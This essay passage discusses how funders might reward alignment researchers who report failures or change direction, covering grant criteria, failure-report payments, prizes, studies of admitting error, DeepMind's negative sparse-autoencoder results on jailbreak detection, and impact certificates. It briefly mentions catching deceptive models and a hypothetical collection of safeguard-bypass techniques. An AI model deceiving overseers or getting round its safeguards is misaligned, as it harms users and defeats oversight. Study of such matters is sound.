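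The funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's record and ability to make sensible decisions under uncertainty, but it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and at one point required an average of 2.9. The critic replied that a single number doesn't show what the evaluator was measuring.

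One of the fund's managers told him that no functional fund had formalised criteria, and that his own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. The first claim is too strong, given the examples from other fields, but the second is a serious defence, because a researcher with an unusual idea may do better with five evaluators who disagree than with one list of criteria. A grantmaker also warned that groups would chase whatever the funder counted, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had once hoped to compare projects by how much each reduced the risk of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement.

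For researchers who change direction, what is on the list matters more than whether there is one. A funder using the housing model might give most of its points for delivering what the applicant promised, and Teams A, B and C would all do badly. If it instead gave three points for an idea that was reasonable at the time, three for running a decisive test by the agreed date, and four for reporting a bad result within a month or so, Team A would score ten, Team C seven and Team B six.

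Teams could game this list too, for instance by promptly reporting trivial setbacks. The first three points would still depend on someone's opinion of the original idea. But a researcher who read the list before starting would know that an early warning could improve her chances of renewal, and an evaluator who wanted to mark her down for the missing detector would have to explain why.

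## Paying for published reports of failure

Team A's prompt warning in month four helps its funder, but other teams building lie detectors will not hear about it unless somebody publishes it. A failure report is a public account of what researchers tried, why it did not work and what others should conclude.

Most of the value of a published report of failure goes to people who did not write it. Suppose four other teams are each about to spend £60,000 on the same idea, and one team's report persuades two of them to do something else. That saves £120,000. Writing the report properly might take three weeks, or about £5,000 in salary. If the next grant is worth £100,000 to the lead researcher and the report lowers her chance of winning it by ten percentage points, she also has an expected loss of £10,000. She therefore needs about £15,000 to break even, and it would be well worth a funder's money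 to pay her that, because the report saves eight times as much.

A few groups publish their failures without being paid to, as MIRI did in 2020. A brief search found no alignment funder that has required or paid for a failure report, although some may do so in unpublished grant agreements. Nobody knows how alignment researchers would respond to such payments, but it is fairly easy to see how researchers might exploit them.

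### A final payment held back for the report

The funder could withhold the last instalment of a grant until the team publishes its report. Every team should have to publish one, whatever its results, so that publishing isn't an admission of failure. The grant manager would check that the report is complete, and a researcher at another lab would rerun the code behind the main result.

This guarantees a document, but not an honest one. A researcher can collect the money with a cheerful account of a failed project, and a bigger final payment won't make her more candid unless someone may refuse to release it. Suppose candour would cost her L in lost prospects, the funder holds back H, and the checker spots a misleading report with probability c. If the checker always accepts honest reports, she does better to be candid when

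cH ≥ L

If L is £10,000 and the checker catches half of all misleading reports, the funder has to hold back £20,000. If the checker catches one in ten, the funder has to hold back £100,000 of the team's £240,000 grant. Hiring a better checker is probably cheaper and certainly easier on the team.

The easiest way to mislead a checker is to be vague. "Results were mixed and more work is needed" helps nobody because it is true of nearly every project. The funder can refuse any report that doesn't state the claim, the test, the number of cases, the score, and the score that would have counted as success. For example, another team can act on a report that a detector scored 54% on 500 cases when its builders needed 80%.

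Teams can also blame circumstances, such as an engineer who left or computing time that arrived late. This is tempting because it leaves the idea looking sound, so the team can ask for money to try again. It is also harder to police, because circumstances are sometimes to blame. But a team that lost two months to a late delivery will usually have complained at the time, so the checker should give the excuse less weight if it first appears in the final report.

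Holding money back is hardest on people without savings. A university can wait for its last instalment, but a researcher living on the grant may struggle to spend three weeks writing before the money arrives. The funder could pay for the writing time in advance and hold back the rest.

### A prize for the best reports

A prize can go to people the funder never supported, including those whose own funder has closed. A panel of judges would read the reports and pay for the ones most useful to other researchers.

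Past alignment prizes have rewarded new ideas rather than failed ones. According to LessWrong, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds and made 17 awards. It suffered from a lack of prestige and took a lot of its organisers' time. The later ELK prize, for ways of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners.

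That works out at about $8,600 per winner but only $1,400 per entry. A prize for failure reports on the same scale would not compensate a researcher whose agenda had collapsed for three weeks of writing, let alone for any harm to her prospects. It might well attract people whose failed projects had taken only a weekend. The judges would then receive many reports of small failures, most of them about ideas that nobody else was going to try.

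To keep these out, the judges could require evidence that people took the idea seriously beforehand, such as an earlier grant or another team's plans to pursue it. They could also ask a few specialists, before showing them the result, how likely the method was to work. If the specialists say 60%, the failure could change what several teams do next, whereas if they say 2%, it tells people little they didn't already expect.

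Delaney warns in *AI safety prizes* that a prize with technical criteria has to specify exactly what it wants. Letting a panel use its own judgement avoids that problem, but it takes more of the judges' time, and entrants may try to impress the panel rather than do good work. Delaney also points out that prizes discourage collaboration, including the sharing of failed research directions, so teams waste effort repeating each other's steps. A prize for failure reports would reward that sharing, but perhaps too late to prevent the repetition. If the judges pay only for the best report on each dead end, a team that hits one in March has a reason to keep it from its rivals until the December deadline.

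### Credit in the next application

A funder can also reward a report with better odds of another grant. In the example, publishing lowered the researcher's chance by ten percentage points. If the funder reversed that loss and added five points to compensate for three weeks of writing, the report would be worth her while without the funder spending more money.

The reviewers of the new application would check the report, perhaps a year or more after it came out. The delay helps because they can see whether another team has used the report or has since made the idea work. A public report also remains available if the evaluators change, as they can at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

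Applicants would soon learn to report only harmless failures. A researcher might write about an abandoned side project and say nothing about the main agenda, so the credit should depend on a report about the work that the last grant paid for. People whose work succeeded should also be eligible, so that the funder doesn't penalise them for succeeding. They can report the experiments that failed along the way, which most successful projects include.

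Researchers who are leaving the field have little to lose by being candid, and some are leaving because they know exactly what is wrong with their old agenda. Credit is of little use to them, so the funder would need to offer cash for their reports.

In the Alignment Project's first round, AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. A sympathetic reviewer could treat a good failure report as a sign of a capable team, but applicants had no assurance that reviewers would do so. Researchers need that assurance before they decide whether to spend three weeks writing a report.

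### What scientists lose by admitting error

The loss of ten percentage points is a guess. With better evidence, funders could work out how much they need to pay, but the main studies come from other sciences, and none measured how an admission affects a researcher's funding.

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, recruited mostly through psychology mailing lists and social media, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. They randomly assigned participants to imagine that the finding was either their own or a colleague's, and that the original scientist either posted a message admitting to having probably been wrong or still thought the effect was real. Participants then rated the damage to the original scientist's reputation from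 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation.

| What they rated | Colleague who admitted error | Colleague who did not | Self, after admitting error | Self, after not admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding | 2.04 | 2.55 | 2.74 | 3.01 |
| The scientist's other work | 2.05 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| Standing as a scientist | 2.03 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Standing as a colleague | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

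Participants judged colleagues less harshly than they expected to be judged themselves. They were also kinder to colleagues who admitted error and suspected them less of questionable practices in the original study. But the benefit of admitting error was statistically significant only for ratings of the original finding and of the colleague's standing as a scientist. It was negligible for the ratings that covered willingness to work with the colleague again, which are probably the closest to a funder's decision.

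The study offers only limited reassurance to a researcher with a failing agenda. Everyone in the scenarios already knew about the failed replications, so the scientist could only admit the error or dispute it. A researcher whose funder suspects nothing can also keep quiet, and the study didn't compare silence with admission. Every scenario included a failed replication, so the study can't show that failure is harmless. Participants may also have described how they ought to react rather than how they would. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* points to other research suggesting that scientists' fears about failed replications may be well founded.

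Most scientists who lose confidence in their own published findings don't say so publicly. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues surveyed 316 scientists for *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. Only 17% of these cases were a matter of public record. The respondents volunteered through social media and mailing lists, so the true figures could be quite different.

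Rohrer and colleagues also tested a modest reward by offering a place in a journal article to psychologists who submitted signed statements about findings they no longer believed because of their own mistakes. The project's website had about 4,700 page views. The first call ran for about seven months and produced statements on six studies, and a later one brought the total to 13. Yet about 12% of the survey's respondents, or 38 people, had a case that would have qualified. Some had probably never heard of the offer, but a publication was evidently not enough to get most such cases reported.

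Those who did come forward disclosed things that only they could have known. Rickard Carlsson, for example, had claimed to have a new way of measuring stereotypes. He revealed that participants in one of his studies had also taken another test, which he had left out of the paper, and that its results undermined the claim.

The reasons people gave for keeping quiet suggest that money would help only some of them. Among those who had not gone public, 68% weren't sure enough of their doubts and 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. A quarter lacked a suitable place to publish, and 24% worried about how others would see the admission. A funder could provide a place to publish cheaply. It could also ask researchers for their current odds that the idea works, so they can write before they are certain it has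 failed.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) measured reputation by citations, which reflect what other scientists do rather than what they say in a survey. It examined 667 retracted papers and the earlier work of 1,737 of their authors, none of whom had more than one retraction. It matched each earlier paper to others in the same field with a similar citation history.

When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched papers. Five or more years after the retraction, the loss had grown to 12.5%. When the authors had reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers had no statistically significant loss. In both cases, the retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations in the long run.

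Owning up may not be the reason these authors were spared, because authors may be readier to report an innocent mistake than a fraud, and readers would treat the two differently whoever reported them. A retraction is also much more serious than a failure report, which usually leaves the researchers' published papers standing. A failed replication may be a closer comparison, and *Self-correction in science* describes its effect on citations as much weaker than a retraction's, if there is any.

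Azoulay and Greenblatt studied NIH funding, but they couldn't tell which applicants had admitted a failure. A funder could use its own records to compare the renewal rates of grantees who reported a failed agenda with those of grantees who reported success. If the two rates were close, publishing them would reassure researchers more than a promise to tolerate failure.

### Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

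The best-known recent failure report in alignment research came from people who did not have to win another grant. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published negative results on sparse autoencoders, the tools whose progress Casper had tried to forecast a year earlier. These tools break a model's activity into pieces called features, and researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could recognise.

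The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In an April 2024 update, the Google DeepMind team listed its two main goals as applying them to larger models and studying their basic science. The update was a collection of short pieces that didn't merit a full paper, including some negative results, so the team already had a format for publishing disappointing results about sparse autoencoders when they came.

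The problem was that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the method could ever help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, it should already be useful for something. They chose to test it on recognising when a user wants to cause harm, even if the request is disguised by a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.

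They compared a classifier that used the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw internal activity. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some examples looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it. A classifier that relied on a few meaningful features should have done better on the new examples, because it would have had less chance to learn accidental patterns.

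The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on new ones. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that fixing this flaw had tilted the comparison slightly against the autoencoders, because the probe might otherwise have learned the wrong pattern. Funders should want to pay for this sort of detail, since it lets readers decide whether to discount the result.

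The team stopped giving priority to basic research on the method and moved towards other questions, such as how two versions of a model differ and how reasoning models work. It based the decision on more than one experiment, as other projects had also produced disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting poor data. That paper is not entirely independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and the DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, co-wrote it. It also corrected the group's earlier findings. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the paper's results as "substantially more negative" than those the group had posted a few months earlier.

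Other researchers received the DeepMind report warmly but didn't all accept its conclusions. LessWrong promoted it to a wider readership, partly because it published negative results and was careful about how much they proved. In the discussion there, Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at this task. He took the experiment as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about autoencoders. Nanda replied that he would have been content with a narrow loss, but that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. A funder of reports like this should pay for the test and the data, and leave the conclusion open to argument.

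Smith and colleagues were salaried employees, and their team lead could redirect their work. A grantee with the same results would have had to tell the funder that most of a year's work had produced a tool that performed worse than a much simpler one, and then ask for money to do something else. The warm reception on LessWrong shows that other researchers valued the report, but it is poor evidence of how the grantee's funder would have responded.

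The method's role has narrowed since then. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was mostly trying to improve the autoencoders' scores on mediocre measures. He learned more from testing them on real tasks. He now considers them good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's wider change from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it can measure its progress.

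Less than three weeks after Nanda's talk, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every size of Gemma 3 model. The team had trained more than a trillion parameters in total to make them. That is a lot of effort for a method it had given lower priority nine months before, though it had promised in its March report to keep autoencoders as a tool. The new set also used a training technique that the team had described as promising in that report. In February 2026, Anthropic listed autoencoder features among the practical tools it had tried when checking the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

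Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In one comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and a version using autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two also differed in which layers of the model they changed. Much like Nanda, the reviewers recommend starting with a simple probe when the target is known, and see more promise in autoencoders for discovery and for comparisons across many questions. A funder that had rejected every proposal involving sparse autoencoders because of the March 2025 report would have turned away some of the work autoencoders are best suited to.

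## Retroactive payment and impact certificates

A retroactive funder pays for a project after it is done, according to how valuable it proved. Researchers need salaries before then, so somebody else has to cover the cost. One way to arrange this is for researchers to sell shares in an impact certificate, which is a tradable claim on whatever a retroactive funder later pays for the project.

In principle, retroactive funding suits researchers who change direction, because the funder never approved a plan and so can pay for a good result that nobody intended.

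### How the money moves

Scott Alexander explains the mechanism on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with an imaginary campaign for an animal rights law in Norway. The campaigners need $50,000, and Alexander turns them down because he doubts lobbying will work. An investor who disagrees pays $25,000 for half the shares in the campaign's impact certificate, and another investor buys the rest. The law passes. An animal charity decides it would have spent $75,000 to get such a law, so it buys the certificate for that price, and each investor receives $37,500. If the campaign had failed, the charity would have kept its money and each investor would have lost $25,000.

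The investors therefore do much of a grantmaker's job, and they lose money when they choose badly. This could help small projects, which a large funder doesn't have time to investigate but which a colleague or former supervisor may know well. The retroactive funder still has to judge finished work, but it can ignore the many proposals that nobody backed.

The people who do the work can keep some of the shares. A researcher who sells 80% of her certificate receives 20% of whatever the funder later pays. If she sells all of it, she gets nothing more, however well the project goes.

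Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, bought certificates in a small experiment in 2015. Manifund says there was still no notable marketplace for them when it launched its own in 2023, at first to run a trial for Alexander. Certificates have always been a small part of its business, and accounted for only $45,000 of the $2.06 million it sent to projects in 2023.

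### What investors need a failure to be worth

Suppose an alignment project costs $50,000 and investors buy all the shares for that amount. The project has a 30% chance of a success worth $120,000 to the retroactive funder. It has a 50% chance of an informative failure, in which the team runs a good test and shows that the idea doesn't work. In the other 20% of cases, nobody learns much.

If the funder pays only for success, the investors can expect 0.3 × $120,000, or $36,000. That is $14,000 less than they put in, so they won't fund the project. To break even, they need a payment F for an informative failure such that

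0.3 × $120,000 + 0.5 × F = $50,000

which makes F equal to $28,000.

Whether the funder should pay that much depends on how much the negative result is worth to it. If the result would save other teams $100,000 of wasted work, it is well worth $28,000. If it is worth only $10,000, the project has an expected value of $41,000 and investors are right not to fund it. But a funder that never pays for failures will lose good projects of this kind as well as bad ones.

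The break-even figure assumes that investors are sure the funder will pay. If they see a 20% chance that it will have closed or lost interest by then, the payment for an informative failure has to rise to $53,000. The same payment is needed if they are sure the funder will pay but the researcher has kept a fifth of the shares. She too would then have a financial reason to disguise an informative failure as a success, because her share of the payment would rise by $13,400, from $10,600 to $24,000. Her investors would gain four times as much and would have no reason to discourage her.

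Stopping early makes failure much cheaper for the investors and the funder. Suppose that whenever the project ends in an informative failure, the team finds out halfway through and returns the unspent $25,000 to investors who own all the shares. The funder then needs to add only $3,000 for them to break even. But the researcher would give up half her salary, so the terms would have to let her keep some of the unspent money, and the funder would have to make up the difference to the investors.

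### What a share covers after a pivot

Suppose the team has spent $25,000 when it learns that its idea has only a 5% chance of success. It has thought of another project, which would cost the remaining $25,000 and have a 40% chance of success. Success would be worth the same $120,000.

If the shares cover whatever the team does with the money, the team and its shareholders both want it to switch, because switching raises the expected payment from $6,000 to $48,000. The team doesn't have to ask a grant manager to approve the change in writing, and shareholders have no reason to object unless they think the team has misjudged the original plan's prospects.

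If the shares cover only the original project, the shareholders lose their remaining $6,000 of expected value when the team leaves, so they would prefer that the team continue with the bad idea. With a $28,000 payment for an informative failure, they would instead do better if the team published its negative result immediately. The researcher could then sell a new certificate for her new project.

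Broad shares therefore make it easier to pivot, but they also make it hard to say where a project ends. Astral Codex Ten reported that one of its ordinary grants went to a team building software to give students automatic feedback on their answers. After AI models superseded the idea, the team reused parts of the code in another teaching tool and eventually founded a start-up that helps programmers learn unfamiliar code. A team member said the grant directly caused the company to exist. If investors had bought shares in the feedback software, they might have claimed part of the company, and its founders might have replied that it was a different project.

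A separate certificate for each finished paper would avoid that argument. But a researcher can't easily sell shares in a paper she hasn't thought of yet, and a year spent discovering that an agenda is hopeless may not produce a paper. As a compromise, one certificate could cover all the team's work over a fixed period, with an agreement in advance on how old and new shareholders will divide the proceeds if the team raises more money after a pivot.

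Broad shares won't stop researchers from following fashion. If everyone knows the retroactive funder likes a particular subject, investors have as much reason as the researchers to want the team to move into it.

### The forecasting trial

Alexander and Manifund ran their first trial in 2023, limited to forecasting projects. Alexander promised at least $20,000 for successful work. Investors, who had to meet a legal test of wealth or income, spent $33,220 on 18 projects. Six months later, five judges put a dollar value on each project, and the plan was to pay the median of their five values.

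By that measure, the projects were worth $21,125 in total and only one had made its investors a profit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*. Alexander and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, then paid extra for two projects they especially liked. This raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

| Project | Investment | Payment for those shares |
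|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool for deciding how much to bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of forecasts about long-term effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Investors as a group lost money. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio had kept shares worth $4,324 at the final prices, so investors were owed at most about $26,800 of the total. The man who taught the Maryland classes had sold his whole project for $300, so all of the $7,500 was owed to his investor. Alexander regretted this and invited him to ask for help with his other expenses.

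Investors also backed some projects that the funders didn't want. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidise betting on the site Polymarket, and the judges couldn't see what it added to the betting already happening there. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a relative of the founder had put up 93% of that money, so the investment is weak evidence of what independent investors thought. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander observed that an ordinary grant for the cost of the work would have served the founder better.

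Six months was too short for at least one ambitious project. Devansh Mehta was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India, and one judge valued the unfinished work at $50,000, while the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice: they could take the $1,000, or wait and get up to $10,000 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed. He recognised that judging unfinished work had forced him to predict the future, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Most alignment agendas would also be unfinished after six months. One reader argued that early payment dates lead investors to favour the projects that show results fastest, even when slower ones are worth more.

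The trial gives little reason to think that judges would reward a pivot. Chen, one of the judges, recalled in Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores* that he had expected to compare the impact of very different projects but mostly checked whether people had delivered what they said they would. A team that had dropped its plan for a good reason would have started at a disadvantage. However, the judges were instructed to consider what an unfinished project's current state suggested about its future, so a sympathetic judge could have given credit for a promising change of direction.

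Chen also said someone might persuade him to double or halve any of his valuations. If a funder's judges are that uncertain, an informative failure that investors need to sell for $28,000 might fetch $14,000 or $56,000.

One participant who had raised $540 admitted that none of the promised code, models, data or paper had come out, and blamed taking on too many things and polishing the work for too long. The account was admirably honest, but other researchers could learn little about forecasting from it. A funder that pays for informative failures would have to reject such reports, which could make the next person less candid.

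### A market that might have given early warning

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Manifund ran another round for projects that served users of the forecasting site Manifold, and paid $16,000 to 12 of them. Judges made offers every month instead of only at the end, but they valued only the work done so far. Shareholders expected higher offers later, so they accepted none until the final month. The judging was slow and rather dull, and fewer of Manifold's staff took part each time.

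Manifund also added software that always quoted a price for shares, so investors could trade without finding someone to trade with. This might be the most useful part of an impact market for a research funder. If the people closest to a team start selling, the funder could learn from the falling price that the agenda is failing months before the team admits it.

It didn't work well in this round. The software let people sell shares they owned, but didn't let them bet against a project they had never invested in. This may be why Manifund found that every price was too high. The best projects had raised no money from investors, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

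### The 2024 round and its missing payments

The next round was meant to test the market with serious buyers. Alexander gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects in many fields, and offered most of the applicants he had rejected a place on the impact market. In *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, Munn (2024) introduced five retroactive funders. One was the following year's round of Alexander's grants, and another was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other three belonged to EA Funds: the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund for animal welfare, and a fund for building the effective altruism movement. Together the five gave away very roughly $5 million to $33 million a year.

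They were to value each project as if they had known from the start that it would succeed. If a fund would have granted $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference went well. The rule is simple, but it pays nothing for a well-run project that fails. Investors in the $50,000 alignment project would have been paid only if it succeeded, which had a 30% chance of happening.

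Anyone could invest this time, but they could use their winnings only for charity. Manifund counted 12 projects that reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 in total. About $17,000 of that came from a single donor, who gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and one of them an extra $5,000. The volunteers wrote useful comments and mostly enjoyed themselves, though some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Manifund had hoped for more outside investors. It also noticed that the most obviously good projects had already received ordinary grants, which left investors with the ones Alexander had passed over.

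The funders were due to pay in 2025. In October, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 new grants and added that Alexander had not yet got to the impact certificates. He didn't say whether he meant buying the old ones or starting a new market. None of the five funders appears to have announced a payment for the 2024 projects since then, although they may have paid privately. The Long-Term Future Fund, the most natural buyer for AI safety work, has since closed.

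Investors had some warning that the money was uncertain. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) said the funders had "expressed interest" in giving prizes, which is a good deal weaker than a promise. Someone considering a three-year alignment agenda would need much firmer assurances.

Few of the projects had much to do with alignment. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists the first year of the group AI Safety Tokyo among those that raised enough, along with educational videos whose planned subjects included AI risk. Another of the 12 was a public online test of whether people could tell an AI model from a human. None of these was a long-term research agenda that a team might have to abandon.

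An earlier attempt to attach certificates to writing about AI also failed. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Entrants agreed to do this for five essays, but none won. As far as the public record shows, no retroactive funder has bought a certificate for alignment research through any of Manifund's rounds.

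### Manifund's explanation, and its proposal to use companies

Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* (2026) opens with its author's proposal for a session on impact markets at a conference earlier that year. Christiano and Alexander were among the conference's speakers, but nobody signed up for the session.

Manifund originally hoped that small trials would prove the idea and attract larger funders. It now thinks that impact markets are too complicated to be worth running at such a small scale, and that few people can judge very early projects the way a good angel investor judges start-ups. The 2024 figures support this. The 12 successful projects raised about $4,000 each on average, and their founders had to deal with valuations, auctions and shares to get it. Two days of a skilled evaluator's time on one project might easily have cost more than a quarter of what the project raised.

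Finding someone to pay at the end was even harder. Manifund said in its review of 2023 that most donors think about funding future work and have to be convinced that finished work is worth paying for. A reader of the 2026 post objected that people have little incentive if they aren't certain of payment. Manifund replied that it had never done really large retroactive funding and had little money of its own to spend.

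Manifund still argues that markets coordinate far more people and money than any central planner could, and that philanthropy will need something similar as new AI wealth pours in. It also expects AI models to make unusual projects easier to value. For now, it plans demonstrations with pretend money, in which it will publish estimates of how much good different funds have done and hopes donors will come to trust them. These demonstrations could improve the valuations, but they won't provide researchers with any income.

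More practically, it suggests that people starting charitable projects should set up ordinary companies more often, including public benefit corporations, which commit to a social purpose as well as to profit. A nonprofit funder such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would buy shares in the company. If the work went well, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving would pay the company a prize or buy what it had made. Company law already covers most of the ownership questions that impact certificates raise.

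Investors who hold company shares also keep their stake when a team drops one agenda for another, because they own part of the company, whatever it works on. New companies often make such changes.

But an agenda that ends in a negative result has no product and no customers. Someone would still have to pay the $28,000, and a funder that won't buy an informative failure from a nonprofit is unlikely to buy one from a company. Setting up a company is also a lot of trouble for one researcher who needs $50,000. Nonprofits can't sell shares, and much AI safety work takes place in existing ones, such as the evaluation group METR. Manifund gives this as its reason for continuing to work on certificates.

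### Projects that could do harm

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt raised a more basic objection in 2022. Investors in an impact market share in a project's gains but not its harms, so the market can fund work that everyone expects to do more harm than good.

Suppose a team wants $50,000 to publish a collection of techniques for bypassing AI safeguards. There is a 50% chance that developers will use it to fix their models, which a retroactive funder would value at $200,000, and a 50% chance that it will mostly help criminals and do $400,000 of damage. On average, the project does $100,000 of net harm, before counting its cost. Yet investors can expect $100,000 back, twice what they put in, because they can't lose more than their $50,000. An ordinary grantmaker might also misjudge the project, but she wouldn't make a profit if it succeeded.

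Paying for failure can make this worse, because disasters are often very informative. If the funder paid $28,000 for the lessons of this one, investors would expect $114,000. A funder that buys failures therefore has to exclude those that did serious damage.

Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* acknowledged that AI safety projects are especially risky in this respect. Manifund and Alexander planned to screen out dangerous proposals before investors saw them. They also planned to discourage retroactive funders from buying any project that could have caused harm, given what people knew at the start, even if it turned out well.

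Screening takes up the time of the experts the market was supposed to spare, and those experts may disagree. They could easily reject an obviously reckless proposal, but much useful alignment research could conceivably help someone build a more dangerous system. If they rejected all research with that potential, they would have little left to approve.

The rule for buyers works only if investors believe that every funder will follow it. After a risky project succeeds, the danger tends to look smaller, and a funder may be tempted to reward the result. If there are five possible buyers, investors need only one to break the rule. A funder could instead pay the project's expected value at the start, including possible harms, but it would have to estimate the chances of outcomes that never happened.

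Investors could also put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did damage. This might work for a project that could cost someone $50,000. A deposit can't cover a catastrophe, because no investor could afford one large enough, and everyone who could collect it might be dead.

Pivots also complicate screening, because screeners approve a particular project but broad shares stay valid when the team moves to something else. A team could pass the screening with a harmless plan to study lie detectors and switch six months later to testing ways of defeating them. Sellers of shares that survive a pivot would need to have the new plan screened as well, so the team would again need permission before changing direction.

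## Supporting researchers whose agendas the field has moved past

A researcher who gets permission to change direction still has to become good at something new, and several years of expertise in her old agenda may be much less useful than it was. How much help she needs depends on how far the move sets her back. Nobody seems to have measured that setback in alignment research, but there is good evidence from other sciences.

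### What a pivot costs

Hill and colleagues studied 25.8 million scientific papers for *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. To measure how far a paper had moved from its author's earlier work, they compared the journals cited in each. If a and b list how often the old and new work cite each journal, then

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a researcher's old papers cite journal A three times for every four citations of journal B, and her new paper cites journal B four times and journal C three times. The distance between them is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. It would be 0 if she cited the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if she cited none of the old journals.

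The team called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The gap is partly because different people write the two kinds of paper. It narrowed when the team compared papers by the same researcher. Papers close to the researcher's earlier work were 2.1% more likely to be high-impact, and papers far from it were 1.8% less likely.

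Musser (2026) reports in *Risky Business* that the imbalance against pivots was even more striking among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers. The citation data therefore don't support a hits-based funder's hope that pivots, though usually disappointing, occasionally lead to something great.

The penalty was about the same for young and old researchers, which suggests that losing an established reputation isn't the main cause. Dashun Wang, who co-led the study, told Musser that people who move a long way engage little with existing knowledge in their new field. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than average, but even they had less impact the further the researchers had moved from their earlier work.

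People usually choose when to pivot, and those whose work is going badly may be readier to leave. To avoid this problem, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had relied on someone else's paper that a journal later retracted. These researchers had made no error themselves but had lost part of the basis for their work. In the analysis, which covered 164,988 researchers, those affected made larger pivots after the retraction. Their rate of high-impact papers fell by 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.7 points among those who had relied on the retracted paper more than once. If about 5% of their papers would normally have been high-impact, they lost roughly a twelfth of their high-impact papers, or a seventh in the more dependent group.

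This is the closest available parallel to an agenda the field has moved past, because the researchers had to adapt to something they hadn't caused. But a retraction can also hurt researchers who don't pivot, by making their earlier results less credible, so the pivots may not account for the whole loss.

Hill and colleagues found the penalty in funded work too, so money alone evidently doesn't remove it. However, most research grants pay for a project rather than for time to learn a new subject.

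*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) includes an evaluator's criticisms of an earlier version of the study. The evaluator thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results. For example, a paper that brings a new method into a field may take longer to attract citations. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance. That measure would work especially badly in alignment research, much of which appears on forums and company websites.

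Pivoting can also cost a researcher her funding. In their study of NIH renewals, Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the tenth of grants in which investigators had moved furthest from their earlier work with the tenth in which they had moved least. The first group won renewal 6.9 percentage points less often, a relative difference of 15.2%. If renewal is worth $100,000 to a researcher, her expected loss is $6,900, not counting any time she spends retraining.

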